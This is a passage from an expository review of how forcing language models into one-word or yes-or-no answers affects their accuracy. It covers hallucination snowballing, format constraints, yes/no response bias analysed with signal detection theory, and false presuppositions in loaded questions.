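How much a one-word limit harms an answer therefore depends on where the model can reason. A model with no hidden thinking can rely only on the probability it gives each answer without reasoning, and the reader gets no qualifications. If the model thinks in hidden text and then writes one word, its answer can be as accurate as an unrestricted one, but the reader still sees only "yes". A model that writes "yes" and then explains itself can include qualifications, but the explanation comes too late to improve the answer unless the model takes the "yes" back.

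### Models that answer first and explain afterwards

In 2023, models often answered before giving any reasoning, even when the prompt didn't require it. Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023), in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, tested ChatGPT and GPT-4 on three sets of 500 yes-or-no questions. One set was about whether a number was prime, another about whether any US senator had represented a given state and attended a given college, and another about whether a list of 12 flights connected two cities. The prompts didn't restrict the format of the response, but GPT-4 began with "Yes" or "No" 95.7% of the time and ChatGPT 98.4%. GPT-4 got 16.6% of the questions right and ChatGPT 39.9%.

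Random guessing would have been right about 50% of the time. Every number in the test was prime, and none of the senators or flight routes existed, so the right answer was the same throughout each set. A model biased towards the wrong answer would therefore fail most of that set. The models' mistakes on the prime numbers were all "no", so a general bias towards "yes" cannot explain all their errors.

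After giving a wrong answer, the models always went on to justify it. GPT-4 wrote that 9,677 was not prime because it equalled 13 × 745, which is actually 9,685. When Zhang and colleagues presented each model with the false claims from its explanations in a new conversation, GPT-4 recognised 87.0% of them as wrong, and ChatGPT 67.4%. The researchers call this pattern snowballing. Once a model has written "No", it is likely to continue with a claim that supports that answer, even one it would reject if asked about it separately.

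Some of these checks also allowed only a "Yes" or "No" answer. In one, GPT-4 correctly answered that 10,733 is not divisible by 3. Testing one small factor takes far less work than testing whether a number is prime. Zhang and colleagues cite theoretical work suggesting that models of this design can't solve large enough prime-number or route-finding problems in a single step, unless some standard conjectures in computer science are false. A one-word limit should therefore reduce accuracy most on questions that need several steps in sequence.

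When Zhang and colleagues added "Let's think step by step" to the prompt, the models got every senator question right. Their error rates fell to 10% or less on the prime number questions and 30% or less on the flight questions. An early mistake in the reasoning could still lead to more mistakes, and about 95% of GPT-4's remaining wrong answers contained a false claim that it could recognise as false separately.

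The bad explanations at least gave readers something to check, which a bare "No" does not. For example, a reader with a calculator can find out that 13 × 745 is not 9,677.

*Why does ChatGPT think mammoths were alive December*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives more recent examples. In one, ChatGPT had to say succinctly whether two statements were both false, one of them being that 143 is a composite number. It first said that both were false, then correctly worked out that 143 is 11 × 13, but still concluded that the statement about 143 was false.

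#### Earlier answers in the same conversation

A wrong one-word answer can also affect the answers that follow it. In *Research report incorrectness cascades corrected*, GPT-3.5 completed sentences such as "Apples are (red/blue)" with one word, after the experimenter had added up to ten false answers to the conversation as if the model had given them. After ten false answers, GPT-3.5 answered falsely more than 60% of the time under all ten prompts tested. Under most prompts, it took at least three false answers to push the error rate above 10%. Because every reply was one word long, the study shows that mistakes can spread but not how much the one-word limit contributes.

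The same author had pre-registered a comparison of these two-word choices with "true or false", publishing the hypotheses and method before collecting the data. The author expected "true or false" to produce more mistakes, because the link between "apples" and "red" might help a model choose between two words. "True or false" produced more mistakes under five prompts, fewer under three and made no clear difference under two. Earlier false answers seemed to matter less in the true-or-false format, the opposite of what the author had predicted.

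The author later withdrew the comparison because of a programming error. According to *I was wrong simulator theory is real*, the software had labelled the model's earlier answers as system messages, which normally carry a developer's instructions. Correcting the label dramatically changed the results of the two-word study, so the mixed true-or-false results are not evidence either way.

### Format limits and reasoning accuracy

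*Let Me Speak Freely?* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2024) started a long argument about whether structured formats make models reason worse. It compared free text with formats such as JSON on school mathematics and on puzzles such as joining the last letters of several names. In mathematics, GPT-3.5 scored 76.0% in free text, 74.7% when the prompt only asked for JSON, and 49.3% when the prompt also specified the fields. On the last-letter puzzle, every GPT-3.5 reply in JSON mode, a setting meant to produce valid JSON, put the "answer" field before the "reason" field, so the model answered before writing out any reasoning.

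Claude 3 Haiku's mathematics score fell much further, from 86.5% in free text to 23.4% in JSON with specified fields. Formatting errors may explain much of this drop, because software could not read about 60% of its JSON replies. GPT-3.5 had almost no such failures, so its drop in score is better evidence of worse reasoning.

Restricting the format also helped with some tasks. In JSON mode, Gemini 1.5 Flash was considerably better at picking a diagnosis from 49 diseases, and Tam and colleagues suggest that narrowing the possible answers prevents some mistakes. This fits Koriat and Goldsmith's finding that a list does little harm to people's accuracy when it contains the right answer.

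Kurt replied in *Say What You Mean*, written for .txt, a company that develops structured-output software. He found that one of the JSON prompts contained the instruction to "use the tool" but didn't describe a tool or mention JSON. With better prompts, Llama-3-8B did slightly better on all three reasoning tasks when software enforced the structure. On the last-letter puzzle, it scored 77% with the JSON format enforced and 73% when the same prompt only requested it, or about six questions out of 150. With a plain-text prompt and no enforcement, it scored 65% or 66%, depending on how Kurt extracted the answers. But Kurt's JSON format had a reasoning field of up to 250 characters before the answer, so the result supports formats with room for reasoning and doesn't apply to a bare "yes".

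Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026), in *The Format Tax*, measured the effect of requesting a format separately from the effect of enforcing it. In six open-weight models, the request lowered accuracy by an average of 3.9 percentage points, while the paper attributes only 1.6 points to enforcement. Letting the models reason first, either in a separate reply with no required format or in hidden thinking, recovered most of the loss. Among four commercial models, only the oldest lost accuracy when the prompt requested a format.

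| Average change in accuracy from free text, hidden thinking off | Format requested | Format also enforced |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | −5.2 points | −8.0 points |
| GPT-5.4 nano | +2.5 points | −15.9 points |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | +1.2 points | +1.6 points (JSON only) |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | +2.5 points | +4.3 points (JSON only) |

GPT-5.4 nano's large loss under enforcement came from formats other than JSON. The newer models therefore seem to perform well with a required layout. But all these formats let the model write its reasoning inside the reply, so the table doesn't show how they would perform if limited to one-word answers.

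Averages can also hide changes in individual answers. Even without enforcement, the open-weight models gave wrong answers in the required format to 24.1% of the questions they had answered correctly in free text. Average accuracy fell much less than that, so many other answers must have changed from wrong to right. Some of these changes are probably random, and a second round of free answers, as in the paired test, would show how many.

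*Thinking Before Constraining* (2026) reports that enforcing a format from the first token gave worse results than letting models reason freely and enforcing the format only at the end. The gap was smaller for larger and newer models.

*Constrained Decoding* proves that enforcing a format can't itself reduce accuracy under certain conditions. If a model has finished its reasoning and the format allows the correct answer, blocking the outputs it forbids can only raise that answer's probability, by the same division that turned 6% into 60% in the example of the blocked abstention. The proof counts a correct answer in the wrong layout as a mistake. It also assumes that the format allows the correct answer, so it doesn't cover a yes-or-no question whose correct answer is "neither".

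### Reasoning that the reader can't see

GPT-4's results from 2023 are a poor guide to current models, partly because of hidden thinking and partly because models have become better at working without written steps. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. A month earlier, OpenAI researchers found that this ability closely tracks improvements in pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text.

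If a model can do more of the reasoning before its first token, the direct probability of a correct answer should move closer to the averaged one. One-word answers to multi-step questions should then become more accurate, and writing out the steps should help less. Researchers could measure this by giving each new model the same problems with and without written reasoning.

A model that reasons better still can't qualify a one-word answer, and it doesn't always abstain when it can. In Kim and Jung's test, GPT-5 could reason first and was allowed to abstain, but it sometimes picked a wrong option.

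### Was Obama still president in December?

OpenAI's GPT-4.1, released in 2025, answers "Yes" when told to say in one word whether Barack Obama was still president in December. Most people would take "December" to mean the most recent one, and Obama left office in January 2017. GPT-4.1 also answers that some mammoths were still alive in December, and gives "Enslaved" as the social status of Alabama's Black population in June. It usually assigns these answers a probability close to 100%.

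One explanation is that models lack this assumption and answer "yes" if the animal was alive in any December. *Why does ChatGPT think mammoths were alive December* tests this by asking about other extinct animals. ChatGPT correctly answered "No" for Steller's sea cows, Neanderthals and brachiosaurs, which also lived through many Decembers. It also answered "No" when the question specified mainland mammoths. The post suggests that the mammoth answer comes from the many news stories about a population on Wrangel Island, near Siberia, that survived much longer than scientists had believed.

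Associations also seem to affect answers to a question about Germany. GPT-4.1 gave "Yes" a probability of 100% when asked whether the people ruling Germany on 7 December were Nazis, but only 20% for 12 December. The Nazis ruled on both dates in 1941, so a model that answered "Yes" whenever any year fit would do so for both. The model probably associates 7 December with 1941 because of the attack on Pearl Harbor. A missing assumption about dates therefore doesn't fully explain these results, since the same model interprets similar questions differently.

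The one-word limit doesn't cause all of these mistakes. When ChatGPT could write freely, it still said that mammoths were alive in December, adding that they had lived in regions with Decembers. By definition, that is an ordinary error rather than false assent. By contrast, when GPT-4.1 could answer the Alabama question in a whole sentence, it usually made clear that it was describing the past. The single word "Enslaved" left out that qualification, so a reader could not see how the model had understood the question. These examples don't include a free-form test of the Obama question, so its "Yes" could be either an ordinary error or false assent.

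Hidden reasoning doesn't necessarily correct such a misreading. One of Google's Gemini models reasoned at length about the mammoth question, took it to be about whether the species had ever lived through a December, and replied "Yes". The answer was correct under that interpretation, but the interpretation appeared only in the hidden reasoning.

GPT-5 correctly answered almost all the questions in the post that had defeated GPT-4, although it made mistakes about months at its lowest reasoning setting. It also reliably answered "Yes" when asked in one word whether brachiosaurs had gone extinct by the Triassic period, although they first appeared later, in the Jurassic. "No" would be literally true but would suggest that they were alive in the Triassic, so an accurate reply needs a few more words. This evidence is all informal, since the tests were not systematic and the post's author sometimes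 could not tell whether GPT-4 or GPT-5 had replied.

### Brevity and the correction of false claims

A request to be brief is much milder than a one-word limit, but it can still make models worse at resisting false claims. *Phare* (Le Jeune, Malézieux and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 models with neutral instructions and with ones such as "Answer the question briefly". Some questions came from satirical articles. One asked which country planned to send elite units to protect French institutions if a certain party won the elections, so a model that named a country had accepted an invented plan.

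Telling models to be brief made 11 of the 17 significantly worse at resisting misinformation, with losses of up to 20%. Le Jeune and colleagues used several wordings of each instruction, so a single odd phrase is unlikely to explain the result. Three language models judged the answers by majority vote, and people checked a sample of about 100.

Le Jeune and colleagues suggest that brevity leaves too little room for the detail needed to reject a false claim. That can't be the whole explanation, because "None, that story is satire" rejects a false claim in five words. The instruction may also make a model more likely to treat the question as a request for a name or a fact. A tester could separate these effects by asking for a brief answer while reminding the model that the question may contain a mistake.

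A brief answer can still contain a lot of argument. In *Just the Facts* (2026), an AI model tried to talk people out of conspiracy beliefs, and one version of its instructions called for responses "as short as possible while still being persuasive". With those instructions, the model wrote 52% fewer words per conversation but made only about a third fewer claims, 17.7 instead of 26.2. However, it had been told to argue against the belief, while the models in *Phare* had to recognize on their own that something was wrong.

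### Hedging by a simulated witness

In *Reading Between The Lines*, Vetticaden, Gupta and colleagues (2026) measured how the form of a question affects qualifications in longer answers. They built a simulator in which a language model plays a witness so that lawyers can practise questioning. For each of 300 situations based on real testimony about opioid sales, they made five copies of a conversation with a cooperative witness and ended each copy with a different question.

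| Form of question | Example | Average words | Answers with a hedge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open | "Can you walk me through what you knew about...?" | 175.9 | 96.3% |
| Clarifying | A request to say what "generally aware" meant | 148.8 | 92.7% |
| Closed | "You were aware of..., correct?" | 86.5 | 81.3% |
| Leading | "Would you agree that...?" | 78.8 | 86.7% |
| High-pressure | "Isn't it true you knew that...?" | 68.4 | 82.3% |

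Closed questions halved the length of the answers and lowered the share of answers containing a hedge by 15 percentage points. But the "closed" example is a tag question, so it also suggests an answer. Separating the effect of a closed question from that of a leading one would require a neutral version, such as "Were you aware of...?"

The simulator also makes a witness say less after a leading question, so the design accounts for part of the drop in length. Vetticaden and colleagues used a language model to identify the hedges and did not check that measure against human readers, so they treat the hedging result as secondary.

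If the hedging figures are even roughly right, a one-word limit adds a lot to the effect of a closed question. The simulated witnesses could always say more than "yes", and they qualified more than four-fifths of their answers to closed questions, which a one-word limit would have prevented.

In another test, which came closer to forcing an answer, a lawyer questioned an evasive witness in increasingly narrow terms and finally demanded a direct reply to a statement ending in "correct?". Of the 300 witnesses, 215 accepted the statement, 9 rejected it, 57 gave a qualified answer and 19 kept resisting. A strict yes-or-no rule would have forced the last two groups, 76 witnesses or about a quarter of the total, to choose a word that did not match their answer.

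## Whether models lean towards yes or towards no

In tests of response bias, some models forced to answer "yes" or "no" lean towards "yes" and others towards "no". The same model can also lean in different directions on different sets of questions. The tendency of some people to agree with a statement whatever it says is therefore not a reliable guide to how models will answer.

### Separating knowledge from a lean

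A model that answers "yes" to many false claims may be unable to tell them from true ones, or it may say "yes" too readily. Psychologists separate these two faults with signal detection theory. In this theory, the evidence for each claim is a number that tends to be higher for true claims than for false ones, and the model answers "yes" whenever the number exceeds a threshold.

Let $H$ be the share of true claims to which the model answers "yes", and $F$ the share of false claims to which it does so. The function $z$ turns a share into a position on the bell curve, so that $z(0.5)$ is 0 and $z(0.84)$ is about 1. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, give the two standard measures as

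$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\left[z(H) + z(F)\right]$$

Sensitivity, $d'$, is the distance between the average evidence for true claims and for false ones, in standard deviations. The lean, $c$, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between those two averages. A negative $c$ means the model answers "yes" too readily, and a positive $c$ means it answers "no" too readily.

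Suppose one model answers "yes" to 90% of true claims and 30% of false ones. Its $d'$ is 1.282 + 0.524, or about 1.81, and its $c$ is about −0.38. A second model answers "yes" to 70% of true claims and 10% of false ones. Its $d'$ is also about 1.81, but its $c$ is about +0.38. The two models distinguish true claims from false ones equally well, but the first leans towards "yes" and the second towards "no". Both would score 80% on a test with equal numbers of true and false claims.

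Two models can score about the same while leaning in opposite directions. Dong and colleagues looked at a test of whether a model should call an outside tool, such as a search engine. Gemma-2-9b scored 65% and Phi-3.5-mini scored 64%, but Gemma rarely called the tool and Phi called it most of the time.

A strong lean towards one answer can hide almost all of a model's ability to tell two cases apart. In a pilot reported in *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026), four commercial models judged whether people or AI models had written short German chat messages. No model labelled more than 16% of the AI messages as AI. But Claude Opus 4.6's confidence ratings placed a random AI message above a random human one 69% to 90% of the time, depending on the prompt. The model could partly tell the messages apart, but its threshold for answering "AI" was too high. GPT-5.4-mini's ratings, however,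 put the messages in the right order only 20% to 34% of the time. No threshold can produce a result that far below chance, so the model must have taken evidence for one kind of author as evidence for the other.

### A reported lean towards "no"

In *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, Daniel Braun gave five models nine classification tasks on legal texts in English, German and Polish. A neutral version of a question offered two descriptions, such as "Cap" or "Uncapped" for a clause about liability. Another version asked whether the clause specified a cap and required a "Yes" or "No" answer. In English, all five models gave more answers equivalent to "no" with the yes-or-no version than with the neutral one, with increases of 31% to 203%.

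Braun also asked "Do you disagree...?", to which "no" means agreement. Four of the five models again answered "no" more often than they had picked the second description in the neutral version. Braun concludes that in English the models lean towards the word "no", whether or not it means agreement.

The second comparison uses the wrong baseline. If "no" to the disagreement question means agreeing with the first description, a consistent model would say "no" as often as it picked the first description in the neutral version. Llama-3.1-8B picked the first description 2,915 times but answered "no" to the disagreement question only 1,390 times. By this baseline, all five models said "no" too rarely. A consistent model would also say "no" to exactly one of "Do you agree?" and "Do you disagree?", so half of its answers to the two questions together should be "no". The share was 35% to 40% for four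 of the models and 51% for GPT-4o. These results don't prove a lean towards "yes" either, since the double negative may have confused the models.

Mistral Small's answers to the neutral version also leaned one way. It answered "Cap" for all 1,246 liability clauses, but only half had a cap. Asking for a yes or no raised its accuracy from 50% to 67%, so some of the additional "no" answers were corrections.

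Signal detection needs no neutral version. Adding up Braun's counts for the plain English yes-or-no questions gives these results:

| Model | "Yes" when true ($H$) | "Yes" when false ($F$) | $d'$ | $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B | 96% | 46% | 1.79 | −0.80 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 82% | 37% | 1.26 | −0.28 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 69% | 9% | 1.83 | +0.43 |
| GPT-4o | 68% | 6% | 2.00 | +0.53 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 69% | 6% | 2.09 | +0.54 |

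Three models lean towards "no" and two towards "yes". Gemma and Mistral Small are close to the two invented models above, with nearly equal sensitivity and opposite leans.

The results behind these totals varied by task. Most of Gemma's false "yes" answers, 564 of 794, came from one task, which asked whether a sentence defined a term. On the same task, Llama-3.1-8B moved in the opposite direction from Braun's general result. Of the 1,337 sentences, 691 were definitions. Llama labelled 1,157 as definitions in the neutral version, and answered "yes" for 1,231 when asked directly and for 1,290 when asked whether it agreed.

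Braun found no consistent pattern in German or Polish. Each of those languages had only one task, so the study can't show whether the language or the task made the difference.

### Why the studies disagree

Models given the same task can lean in different directions. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (Hasan, Greff and Grissom, 2026) tested 29 models on questions about likelihood, such as whether a guest who will probably come to a party might come. Half of the question types affirmed the conclusion and half negated it, so a model could not do well by favouring one word. Fifteen models leaned towards "yes" and fourteen towards "no". The smallest Qwen3 model leaned towards "yes", which its overall accuracy of 54.8% does not show. It was right on about 94% of the questions whose answer was "yes" and 10% of those whose answer was "no".

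Hasan and colleagues therefore score each model by the worse of those two figures. A model that always gives the same answer scores zero, and one that answers at random scores 50%. Only nine of the 29 models did better than random, and seven of those nine leaned towards "no", though the researchers had turned off written reasoning wherever they could.

The lean also depends on the task, even for the same models. Bhatt and Ivanova (2025), in *Estimating and Correcting Yes-No Bias in Language Models*, tested 16 open-weight models from four families on two sets of questions, each with as many true answers as false. One set asked about general knowledge, such as whether an iguana basks in the sun. The other gave a sentence of context before each question, such as "Chao is making Yan's job easier. Is Chao helping Yan?" Without added instructions or examples, all four families leaned towards "yes"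 on the first set, and three of the four leaned towards "no" on the second. Adding an instruction and two worked examples reversed one family's lean on the first set. Models trained to follow instructions leaned less, on average, than the base models they came from.

A model's lean can also change between releases. Dong and colleagues asked 44 open models whether using a tool was wise, such as a humidifier in a dry room. They could estimate the lean well for 21 models with reasoning off, and 18 of those were too reluctant to say "yes". But one release of a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model leaned towards "yes" and another leaned towards "no".

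Some of the remaining disagreement comes from scoring. In *Systematic Bias in Large Language Models*, Lu, Zhang and Wang (2025) had five models answer as simulated survey respondents. Support for a set of value statements was 74.5% when the models rated them from 0 to 10, but 60.7% when they had to say yes or no. The size of this gap depends partly on the researchers' decision to count any rating above 5 as support, and it would have been smaller with a cut-off of 7.

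### Correcting a lean

If a model leans steadily one way, a developer can in principle move its threshold back. Bhatt and Ivanova tried two ways of doing so. Their generic correction measures how likely the model is to write "yes" or "no" when there is no question at all, and subtracts that preference from its answer to each real question. Their specific correction uses other questions from the same set. For question $i$, let

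$$s_i = \log p(\text{yes} \mid i) - \log p(\text{no} \mid i)$$

An uncorrected model answers "yes" when $s_i$ is above zero. A corrected model answers "yes" only when $s_i$ is above the average $s$ for the other questions, which cancels any constant preference for "yes" or "no".

The specific correction brought the average lean close to zero on both sets of questions and raised accuracy by 1% to 7% of its previous level. The generic correction was unreliable. In one case it removed only about 56% of the lean, and in another it overshot, leaving a lean in the opposite direction slightly larger than the original. A model's preference for yes or no when given no question is evidently a poor guide to its preference on a particular task.

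The specific correction works because half of the answers in each set should be "yes". If a bank used it to screen payments of which 2% were fraudulent, it would push the model towards flagging about half of them. The correction also requires access to the model's probabilities, and it can't restore a qualification that the format left out, because the output is still one word.

Dong and colleagues moved the threshold by changing models' internal activations instead. This did not significantly change sensitivity. Accuracy improved in models that had been too cautious and fell in those that had been too ready to act, as the theory predicts.

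### "No" in place of "I don't know"

Models may lean towards "no" partly because they say it when they don't know the answer. Song, Yu and Yoon (2025), in *A Multifaceted Analysis of Negative Bias in Large Language Models*, first allowed each of four models to reason and to say that it didn't know. For each model, they sorted the questions into those it answered correctly, those it got wrong and those on which it abstained. They then put each question in two restricted forms, one that demanded "yes" or "no" and one that offered two options with the same meanings, spelled out in words.

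If a model says "no" because it has judged the claim to be false, it should choose the matching option just as often. Song and colleagues measured the difference by writing $\Delta$ for accuracy on questions whose answer is "no" minus accuracy on those whose answer is "yes", and comparing the two forms:

$$\text{negative bias score} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\Delta_{\text{yes/no}} - \Delta_{\text{options}}\right)$$

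The score was positive in 24 of 28 combinations of model and question set for questions on which the model had abstained. The lean was weaker when the model had relevant knowledge, whether correct or not. Labelling the choices "(A) Yes" and "(B) No", so that the model answered with a letter, reduced the lean in most cases for three of the four models.

The researchers also let the models answer "Unanswerable". On questions that GPT-4o had been unable to answer and whose true answer was "yes", it changed 62% of its "no" answers and 34% of its "yes" answers to "Unanswerable", so the "no" answers had more often been guesses. This fits Parikh's evidence that "no" can stand in for a refusal. But on questions that Qwen2.5-7B knew, it also changed 60% of its correct "no" answers to "Unanswerable", compared with only 9% of its correct "yes" answers.

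Step-by-step reasoning increased the bias towards "no" in most of these tests. But in tests of newer models, *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) found that reasoning removed most of a very strong bias towards "no" in Claude Sonnet 4.5, though it left other biases in place in other models.

With plainly worded claims, a model that says "no" when it doesn't know will affirm fewer false ones than a model that guesses, but its "no" is still unsupported.

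### One word, two possible questions

A model can also answer "no" because it judges whether a claim is true when the question is whether the user believes it. Nguyen and Salim (2026), in *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts*, gave ten open-weight models statements in the form "I believe that X. Do I believe that X?" The options were yes, no and undeterminable. The right answer is always "yes", whether or not X is true, because the user has just stated the belief. Half of the 1,000 claims were false, and on those the models were right 28 percentage points less often than on the rest.

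The models seem to have checked whether X was true. When their written reasoning included this check, they were right on 25.1% of the false claims, compared with 75.8% when it did not. Some prompts may encourage both fact-checking and mistakes, so Nguyen and Salim also changed the instructions to test whether fact-checking was the cause. Across four phrases such as "I believe" and "I am certain", accuracy on false claims was 48.3%. Forbidding fact-checking raised it to 80.7%, and requiring fact-checking lowered it to 37.2%.

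The wording of the belief also affected the result. Among 18 expressions, the gap between true and false claims was widest for "I vaguely remember", at 50 points. The gap reversed for "I seriously doubt", with models doing 14 points worse on true claims. Fact-checking would produce such a reversal, because a model that considers a claim true would tend to reject the idea of doubting it. Changing the order of the options did not remove the effect.

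When the researchers reduced the weight given to the words of the claim while Llama 3.1 8B was answering, its correct answers about belief in false claims rose from 59% to 71%, while its accuracy at judging whether those claims were true fell only from 83% to 80%. The same change had little or no consistent effect in the other nine models.

Suppose an insurer's software asks a model "Does the customer believe the repair was faulty?" and accepts only yes or no. The customer's letter complains at length about the repair, but the attached report says the work was sound. If the model answers "no", the insurer may record that the customer is satisfied. In a free-form answer, the model could write "Yes, although the report found no fault", and a reader could see if it had confused what the customer believes with whether the repair was actually faulty.

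### Controls for a sound test

A single yes-or-no question can't show why a model chose its answer. The model may have responded to the word, its meaning or its place in the list of options, so a tester has to vary these separately.

| Control | Example | Fault that it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| True and false versions | "Is Canberra the capital of Australia?" and "Is Sydney the capital of Australia?" | The same answer whatever the facts |
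| Negated wording | "Is it false that Canberra is the capital of Australia?" | A preference for one word, or failure to notice the negation |
| Swapped labels | "A" for yes and "B" for no, then the reverse | A preference for a particular label |
| Changed order | "Answer yes or no", then "Answer no or yes" | A preference for the first or last option |

Using every combination gives 16 versions of each question. Huang used this kind of design to test ten recent commercial models on a set of moral dilemmas, asking each model both whether it approved of an action and whether it opposed the action. With reasoning off and "yes" printed first, Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered "no" to both questions so often that its lean was −0.91 on a scale from −1 to +1. With "no" printed first, the lean was about −0.49. The average of these figures, −0.70, is the model's lean towards the word "no", and half their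 difference, −0.21, is the effect of the order.

A test that reverses both the question and the answer order can still miss a model's lean if it uses only yes-or-no questions. GPT-5.6-Luna had a lean close to zero on Huang's yes-or-no questions. When Huang replaced the words with neutral labels and balanced those as well, the model favoured the affirmative answer by 0.42, whichever way the question was worded. A preference for the word "no" may have cancelled out this lean in the yes-or-no version.

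The results of swapping labels can be hard to interpret if the question changes too. In a second experiment, Lu and colleagues had models classify news headlines. The share classified as positive was 23.2% when "yes" meant positive and 59.3% when "no" did. This is strong evidence of a bias towards "no", but the question was "is this headline positive?" in the first case and "is this headline negative?" in the second, so the wording may have contributed. With the neutral letters K and L, the share classified as positive was 24.6%.

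Negation needs the most care because people often use "Is it not correct that...?" to invite agreement, even though it literally means the same as "Is it incorrect that...?" When Hasan and colleagues compared wordings of this kind, Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered "yes" 23.5% of the time with "incorrect" or "invalid" and 84.5% of the time with "not correct" or "not valid". Many of those later "yes" answers may have meant "yes, it is correct", but a tester who scored them literally would count them as errors.

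Dong and colleagues used reversed questions such as "Is using the tool a mistake?" to separate reluctance to recommend a tool from a bias towards the word "no". In four of the 16 models tested this way, that bias accounted for nearly all of the apparent caution. The other 12 remained cautious after the researchers corrected for it.

*FramingQA* (2026), a benchmark of differently worded questions, found that a model can have moderate average accuracy but almost no consistency from one wording to another. It is therefore better to report both average accuracy and how often a model gives compatible answers to every version of a question.

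Signal detection requires a correct answer for each question, which contested opinions don't have. To measure false assent, a tester can replace the correct answers with the model's own free-form ones. $H$ is then how often the model says "yes" in the forced format to claims it affirms in free-form answers, and $F$ is how often it says "yes" to claims it rejects in them. Claims that the model qualifies or declines to judge belong in a separate count, because neither "yes" nor "no" matches its free-form answer.

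### What a lean towards "no" costs

Suppose the two invented models from the start of this section each check 1,000 claims, half of them true, and each makes 200 errors. The model that leans towards "yes" affirms 150 false claims and denies 50 true ones, while the model that leans towards "no" affirms 50 false claims and denies 150 true ones.

Which lean does less harm depends on how common true claims are and how serious each kind of error is. If only 100 of the 1,000 claims are true, the first model gives 90 correct "yes" answers and 270 false ones, so 75% of its "yes" answers are wrong. The second gives 70 correct and 90 false, so 56% are wrong, but it misses 30 true claims where the first misses 10. If each claim is that a patient has cancer, the 20 extra misses could matter more than the 180 false alarms avoided.

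Answering "no" protects against false assent only when the question states the doubtful claim positively. If a patient asks "Is it safe to take these medicines together?", a model that habitually says "no" gives a cautious answer, but if the patient asks "Is it dangerous to take these medicines together?", the same answer means that the combination is safe. A loaded question can make the result even worse, since answering "no" to "Has the mayor stopped taking bribes?" implies that the mayor is still taking them.

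## Loaded questions, leading wording and repeated demands

The word "stopped" makes "no" a misleading answer to "Has the mayor stopped taking bribes?" if the mayor never took any. "The mayor has stopped taking bribes" and "The mayor has not stopped taking bribes" contradict each other, but both assume that the mayor used to take them. Linguists call such an assumption a presupposition. Negating an ordinary claim, such as "The mayor took a bribe", removes the accusation.

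*LLMs Struggle to Reject False Presuppositions when Misinformation Stakes are High* (Sieker, Lachenmaier and Zarrieß, 2025) explains that presuppositions also remain when a sentence becomes a question. "Has the mayor stopped taking bribes?" therefore presupposes that the mayor used to take bribes and leaves open only whether the bribes continue. The accurate reply depends on whether the mayor took bribes in the past and whether the mayor takes them now. Of the four possible cases, "yes" and "no" cover only the two in which the mayor used to take bribes.

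| Did the mayor take bribes before? | Does the mayor take them now? | Accurate reply |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | "Yes" |
| Yes | Yes | "No" |
| No | No | "The mayor has never taken any" |
| No | Yes | "The mayor has only just started" |

Answering only "no" in the third case will lead a reader to assume the second, even though "no" is arguably correct because nobody can stop what they never started. People sometimes prevent this misreading by saying "No, he hasn't stopped, because he never started," but a yes-or-no limit removes the explanation.

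Many ordinary words carry presuppositions. "Do doctors know that this herb cures diabetes?" assumes that it does, because nobody can know something false. "Does the company regret hiding the defect?" assumes that it hid one. Even "the" can do this, as in Loftus and Zanni's question to their students about "the broken headlight."

A compound question can join a true claim to a false one, as in "Is the planet warming, and is the sun the main cause?" Answering "yes" accepts both claims. Answering "no" is defensible because they aren't both true, but a reader may take it to mean that the planet isn't warming. If a question joins $k$ independent claims, there are $2^k$ combinations of true and false. "Yes" fits only one of them, so "no" leaves $2^k - 1$ possibilities open, or seven for a question with three parts.

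A "yes" to a compound question is false assent if the model would freely affirm only one of the parts. A "no" may be accurate, but the reader learns little from it. The person asking can fix this by asking about each claim separately. They can fix a loaded question similarly, by first asking whether the mayor ever took bribes, but only if they notice the assumption, which is harder to spot than the "and" in a compound question.

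### Tests of loaded questions

Models can accept an assumption in a question even if they deny it when asked about it directly. *Won't Get Fooled Again* (Hu, Luo and colleagues, 2023) introduced FalseQA, a set of 2,365 questions with false premises, each paired with a lightly edited version whose premise is true. Only 8.5% of the false-premise questions called for a yes or no. In a pilot, five models were asked "Are tigers' eggs bigger than chicken's eggs?" and all five accepted that tigers lay eggs, but four of them correctly denied it when asked directly.

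Two of the five had started with "No", one because it said tigers' eggs are smaller than chickens' eggs and the other because it said they are the same size. Without the explanations, both answers would have looked like sensible denials. The models are now mainly of historical interest. Hu and colleagues found that a few hundred training examples taught most of the larger models to spot false premises like this one, and ChatGPT already handled the sample questions well.

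Two studies from 2025 used harder material from German politics, in German, with the same three models. In *Can LLMs Ground when they (Don't) Know*, Lachenmaier, Sieker and Zarrieß started with 38 policy claims on which German parties had stated their positions for the 2024 European elections. They reversed a party's position and wrote questions that assumed the false version, such as whether voters had discovered that the conservative CDU/CSU wanted to replace the euro with a national currency, which it did not. Each model answered 882 of these questions three times.

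In the other study, Sieker and colleagues used 1,104 questions about invented events. Each question assumed that a politician had done something at a rival party's conference, such as giving a speech or singing karaoke. Annotators in both studies judged whether the model had accepted the false assumption, rejected it or given an unclear answer.

| Model | Party positions: accepted | Party positions: rejected | Conference events: accepted | Conference events: rejected |
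|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 41.4% | 38.1% | 10.0% | 84.1% |
| Llama-3-8B | 31.3% | 20.7% | 50.0% | 15.6% |
| Mistral-7B | 64.1% | 10.4% | 91.5% | 2.4% |

GPT-4o was much better at rejecting the conference events, probably because they were so odd. It rejected 94% of the unlikely activities, such as karaoke, and 74% of the likely ones, such as speeches. The two small models accepted more of the conference events than of the false party positions, so implausibility doesn't help every model reject a false assumption. Neither study included a low-stakes subject for comparison, so neither shows that high stakes make models worse, despite the title of Sieker and colleagues' paper.

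Negating the question made almost no difference to GPT-4o, which rejected the conference events in 84.5% of plain questions and 84.9% of negated ones. Llama did somewhat worse on negated questions, rejecting the events in 16.3% of them compared with 20.5% of plain ones.

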